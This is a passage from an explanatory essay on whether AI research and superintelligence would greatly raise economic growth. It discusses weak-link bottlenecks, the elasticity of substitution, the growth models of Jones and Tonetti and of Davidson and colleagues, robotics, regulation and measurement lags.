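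Cunningham and colleagues describe one way this could happen. An AI optimizing only for higher test scores might discover how to learn from very few examples and keep learning as it works. The shortage of training data would then limit its other skills far less.

Humans show that learning from much less data is possible. By Davidson and Houlden's rough count, a person who takes in one piece of information a second for 30 years receives about a billion, whereas language models train on trillions of tokens. Companies would also have good reason to look for a method that learns this efficiently, since it would improve test scores and save money. But an AI that is good at small, measurable improvements might not find such a method, or might not recognise it in a small experiment. Even an excellent learner would need some feedback, and a biologist who can learn from ten experiments instead of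 a thousand still has to wait for those ten to finish.

New video games would be an easy way to test whether an AI can learn generally. Erdil told Patel he expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam soon, but that alone would not show general learning, because a company could train its model on thousands of similar games. It would be much more informative to measure how many hours of practice an AI needs to learn a game unlike any it has seen. If each new model needed fewer hours, approaching the number a person needs, and the same happened with unfamiliar office jobs, that would be strong evidence of a general learning method.

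AI companies could run a more direct test by changing only the learning algorithm and measuring the effect on checkable and hard-to-check work. If the training data changed too, a rise in broad skill might only mean that the company had paid specialists in more fields to write training examples. If algorithms kept improving rapidly for a year or two while practice times and performance on hard-to-check work barely changed, the acceleration would probably be narrow.

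## Whether superintelligence would raise economic growth

A forecaster could accept that AI research will lead to general superintelligence and still expect the economy to grow by only 3 or 4 per cent a year. Acemoglu's forecast was low partly because he assumed that AI could do few tasks profitably, but another argument for modest growth applies even if AI can do most of them. Nearly everything people buy depends on many kinds of work, and whichever kind stays scarce limits how much can be produced. This may help to explain why the median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s after very rapid AI progress.

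Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. The idea owes much to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about an article by Charles Jones, uses computing as an example. Desktop computers now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but their users' productivity has risen far less, and US income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

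### If half of all tasks became free

Imagine that AI can do half of all tasks and people have to do the rest, with each half making up half of total costs. The effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, this time between tasks rather than between researchers and computing power. If *σ* is one half, the tasks are strong complements, and

output = 1 / (0.5/*a* + 0.5/*h*)

where *a* is the amount of work AI does on its tasks and *h* is the amount people do on theirs, both compared with today.

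| AI work (*a*) | Human work (*h*) | Total output | Extra output from another 1% of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | None |

Output only doubles, even when AI does unlimited work for nothing, because the human half becomes the bottleneck.

The table assumes that people do no more of their own tasks than before. If all the workers replaced by AI moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already doing them, *h* would double and output would quadruple.

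The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for how much output rises when some tasks become unlimited and free. If those tasks account for a share *s* of costs and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)), where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Tasks that become free | Share of costs | Output if *σ* = 0.3 | Output if *σ* = 0.5 | Output if *σ* = 0.75 |
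|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of the economy | 50% | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| All but 5 per cent | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a *σ* of 0.3, so in their view free and unlimited cognitive work would make the economy only about a fifth larger. But even a one-time gain can mean very fast growth if it arrives quickly. If this gain were spread over two years, the economy would grow by about 9 per cent a year.

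There is good evidence that *σ* is below 1. Studies of how easily businesses can replace workers with machines almost always find an elasticity below 1, often between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that *σ* must be lower than these estimates, because the estimates also include the effect of businesses shifting whole tasks from workers to machines.

Their other evidence is that the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent in 2000 to 3 per cent, while computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if computers were becoming plentiful and other things were holding back output. But the fall doesn't show that *σ* is as low as 0.3. With a *σ* of 0.3, a thousandfold rise in computing power would have cut computers' share to almost nothing, unless they also took over many new tasks.

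### What past automation implies

To estimate how fast machines have taken over work, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each of several industries and in US business as a whole. Each task had to be something people could do in principle and had to exist both in 1950 and today. ChatGPT then estimated how far businesses had automated each task in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. In a typical year they took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks people were still doing.

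Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official data on output, pay and investment. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most past growth therefore came from machines taking over tasks from people. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 per cent of later TFP growth would not have happened, even if existing machines had improved as much as they did.

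These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half as high as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the "key 'weak link'" in their results.

They then simulated the future from 2020 with a model based on this history. In the January version, output per person is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate (about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year), and 19 per cent higher by 2060. In the March version, the gain by 2060 is 13 per cent.

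### Why any explosion comes so late

The slow start occurs in this model even though AI can speed up research. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises. A fixed share of the extra output pays for more research, which produces more ideas.

Whether growth explodes depends on how much income per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 per cent. If income rises by more than 1 per cent, each round of the loop funds a larger one. Jones and Tonetti estimated the rise at 1.40 per cent in January. In March they changed several inputs, including *σ*, and got 0.95, just below the threshold. The projection for 2060 changed much less than this might suggest, so the model's results are fairly consistent for the next few decades but provide little evidence about whether growth eventually explodes.

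Growth starts slowly because early automation leaves many weak links in place. If *σ* is one half, making half of all tasks free doubles output, and doubling it again requires making half of the remaining tasks free, so the biggest gains come at the end. If machines each year take over 1.7 per cent of the tasks people still do, they will have taken over half in about 40 years. The pace rises in the simulation as ideas accumulate, but only gradually. A Princeton summary (2026) of a talk by Jones and Tonetti puts the delay before any explosive growth at 75 years.

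Growth after that depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the simulation based on past automation, these futures look the same for about 75 years, so we could not tell from growth figures over the next few decades which one we were in.

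Even if some tasks remained weak links permanently, the economy could grow a great deal before they limited growth. Jones and Tonetti's formulas imply that raising automation from 81 to 97 per cent would increase income per person more than tenfold, provided people could move to the remaining tasks.

Jones and Tonetti ran a second simulation, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In lecture slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed a faster version in which growth reaches 13 per cent.

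The 4 per cent figure is therefore an estimate of what happens if AI continues the pattern of earlier machines, not a forecast of growth after superintelligence. Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Jones and Tonetti made a fairly small change to the first simulation by assuming that AI also made all research 25 per cent more productive, on top of the historical trend. This raised the gain by 2040 from 4 per cent to 22 per cent. METR's estimates for Anthropic suggest a much larger effect on AI research, but nobody has shown a similar gain across research as a whole.

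### Coey's objection

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has only one stock of ideas. A better training algorithm and a better tractor both add to this stock, which improves machines at every task. The model therefore cannot represent AI that improves AI. A real AI company can immediately use a better AI system in its own research, whereas in the model the whole economy has to grow before it can spend more on research.

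The March version, which came out after Coey wrote, still has a single stock of ideas. The simulation based on the computer industry doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes machines improve faster but doesn't include an AI feedback loop that would cause this.

Coey also thinks companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, since whatever is scarce earns high returns when weak links limit output. If a shortage of electricians became the main limit on the economy, a robot that could rewire a house would be very valuable. Coey also suggests adding a separate stock of digital workers to the model, which companies could increase by investing in AI. That would address the main reason for slow growth in the model, the limited supply of human labour.

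These are strong objections to using the 4 per cent figure as a forecast for a world with self-improving AI, but they don't refute the idea of weak links. Even if superintelligence arrived in 2028, work that needs carers and builders could still limit economic growth, and the table of free tasks would apply however quickly AI had reached that point. Coey also concedes that proposing extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

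### Loops through software, chips and output

A few economists have built such a model, starting from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked under what conditions Good's intelligence explosion would follow. The paper's simplest model works like the equation behind the earlier table of growth shapes. Another treats the economy as a set of tasks. In that model, bottlenecks could hold back growth, but growth could explode if AI fully automated both research and the production of goods.

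*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models AI software separately from the chips it runs on and from the rest of the economy, with several connected feedback loops.

1. AI does some of the research on software, and better software lets the same chips do more work.
2. AI also does some of the research on chips, so each dollar buys more computing power.
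3. The larger AI workforce helps to produce other goods and services, and output rises.
4. Some of the extra output pays for more chips and more research, which strengthens the first three steps.

The last step is stronger than in today's economy because, as in Korinek and Suh's model, once AI takes over a task, businesses can expand the workforce for that task by buying chips.

Growth explodes if a dollar spent on running AI eventually leads to more than a dollar of extra output. If an extra dollar of output leads to another 50 cents, then 25, and so on, the total is two dollars. If each round is 90 per cent as large as the last, the total is ten dollars, and at 100 per cent the total has no limit. Small increases in automation therefore add much more output when this percentage is already close to 100.

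### The 13 per cent threshold

In this model, AI has to take over only 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector for growth to become explosive. At 8 per cent, the economy's steady growth rate doubles. Davidson and colleagues based these figures on labour's share of income and on estimates of how quickly research gets harder in each field.

Chips are one reason the threshold is so low. Research on computer hardware has been unusually productive, so automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. The threshold also doesn't have to be the same in every sector. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors, and income becomes infinite within six years. However, an economy only just above the threshold might take many decades to reach that point.

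The result depends on assuming that there are no weak links. Davidson and colleagues combine tasks with the Cobb-Douglas formula, which sets *σ* at 1, so enough AI work can always make up for a shortage of human work. In the earlier example, where AI does half of all tasks, a hundred times as much AI work raises output tenfold, and a million times as much raises it a thousandfold. If *σ* were one half, output would never more than double, however much AI work increased.

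This is the most important difference from Jones and Tonetti's model. The 13 per cent figure shows that the loops could be very powerful when bottlenecks are weak, but it is not a measured tipping point for the real economy. The evidence for a *σ* below 1 counts against treating it as one, and Davidson and colleagues themselves believe bottlenecks are important.

### Restoring the bottlenecks

When *σ* is below 1, extra AI workers eventually add almost nothing, as the last column of the first table shows. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". The loop weakens because each round of investment buys more of what is already plentiful. If AI took over no further tasks, the acceleration would fade, even if it had already taken over far more than 13 per cent of tasks.

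But AI can also take over new tasks, and Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still explode if AI does this fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's equations give a rough idea of how fast is enough. If machines take over a fraction *x* of the remaining human tasks each year, and capital's share of income stays steady, automation adds about *x*/(1 − *σ*) to yearly growth. The table uses their *σ* of 0.3.

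| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Time to automate half of them | Addition to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (US business since 1950) | 41 years | 2.4 points |
| 4.2% (the computer industry, 1987–2017) | 17 years | 6 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 14 points |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 29 points |

Growth would be explosive, at 20 per cent a year, even if weak links greatly constrained output. If *σ* were zero, so that tasks were useful only in fixed proportions, automation would still add 20 percentage points a year, because people would move to the remaining tasks and do more of them. Someone who expects modest growth after superintelligence therefore needs a reason to think that AI would spread slowly to new tasks, or that people and machines could not move to the remaining ones quickly enough.

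There are plausible reasons for both. A programmer who loses a job cannot quickly retrain as an electrician, and the easiest tasks may be automated first. The calculation also assumes that machines improve enough at each new task to be worth using.

Fast research could also be hard to sustain, because only so many researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the usual growth models for ignoring this limit, though its author still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion.

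### Robots and physical building

Many of the remaining tasks are physical. Jones and Tonetti give examples of jobs that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. An AI could be better than any human organisation at science and business and still need people to do work like this.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, predicts that by about 2030 machines will do better than people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. Its author expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest simulation. If general-purpose robots arrive that soon, human labour will no longer be the weak link, and *σ* will matter much less. But much of the case for this date depends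 on a large extrapolation from METR's trend in software tasks to physical work. Robots that learn well in a laboratory still have to become cheap and reliable.

In a review of the research, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, which would require robots, would dramatically raise growth because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone.

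Robots would still need resources to build with. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the economy starts with $2.50 of buildings and equipment for each dollar of yearly output, and 5 per cent of this capital wears out each year. For capital to grow by 30 per cent a year, yearly investment would have to equal 35 per cent of existing capital, or 87.5 per cent of output. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 per cent of output. If better technology halved the capital needed for each dollar of output, the required investment would fall to about 44 per cent, still more than twice the assumed rate. Sustained growth of 30 per cent a year therefore probably requires much more productive machines as well as more of them.

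Land and natural resources would remain scarce even if robots did all the work. Conversable Economist notes that AI cannot create more of either, which limits the production of energy and physical goods. Bayesian Investor also expects energy to hold back growth after 2030. A superintelligence might find ways to use much less land or to get more energy from sunlight, but it would have to build the equipment first.

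### Regulation and adoption

Governments and organisations can be weak links too. An AI might design a promising medicine in an afternoon, but a regulator could still require years of trials in patients. A new power station may need planning permission and the consent of people who live nearby. Unlike a shortage of land, these are limits that governments can choose to relax. Competition between countries might push them to do so, but accidents or job losses might lead them to keep or tighten the limits.

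Businesses also take time to reorganise. Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but factories did not finish switching to electric power until the 1940s, according to Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the US Senate. Rinehart quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the electric factory "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Jones adds that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a race for driverless cars in 2005.

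The comparison with electricity may be too pessimistic, because a superintelligent AI could help redesign the factory and train the staff, which an electric motor could not do. Companies might also need less reorganisation to adopt a digital worker that can use the same software and email as a human employee. But they can usually adopt one only as fast as their managers, customers and insurers will accept it. New companies run mostly by AI could avoid some of these delays, and competition from them might force older companies to change.

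### The lag between capability and measured output

Even rapid progress would take time to appear in economic statistics, since most of the benefit of a better AI model comes only once other businesses use it. If AI invents a new kind of factory, somebody has to build the factory before it adds to economic output.

Falling prices can make AI's benefits harder to see in economic statistics. If AI makes legal advice almost free, people may get far more of it while spending less, and legal advice becomes a smaller part of the economy. Statisticians try to adjust for lower prices and better quality, but this is difficult for new services. Gross domestic product (GDP) also leaves out much of what people value. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research might give people several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more to them than its effect on economic growth.

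AI could cause harm before it raises growth. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI because most of them have to be strengthened before growth takes off, but damaging a single link can be enough to cause a disaster. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system while adding very little to GDP.

Growth statistics are therefore a poor early warning of either an intelligence explosion or explosive growth. A better early warning of explosive growth would be the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. A rise from about 2 per cent to 10 per cent would be strong evidence that AI was changing the economy in a way earlier technologies had not, especially if the tasks included physical work. Nobody yet measures this share well, and Jones and Tonetti's reliance on ChatGPT shows how much the data would need to improve.
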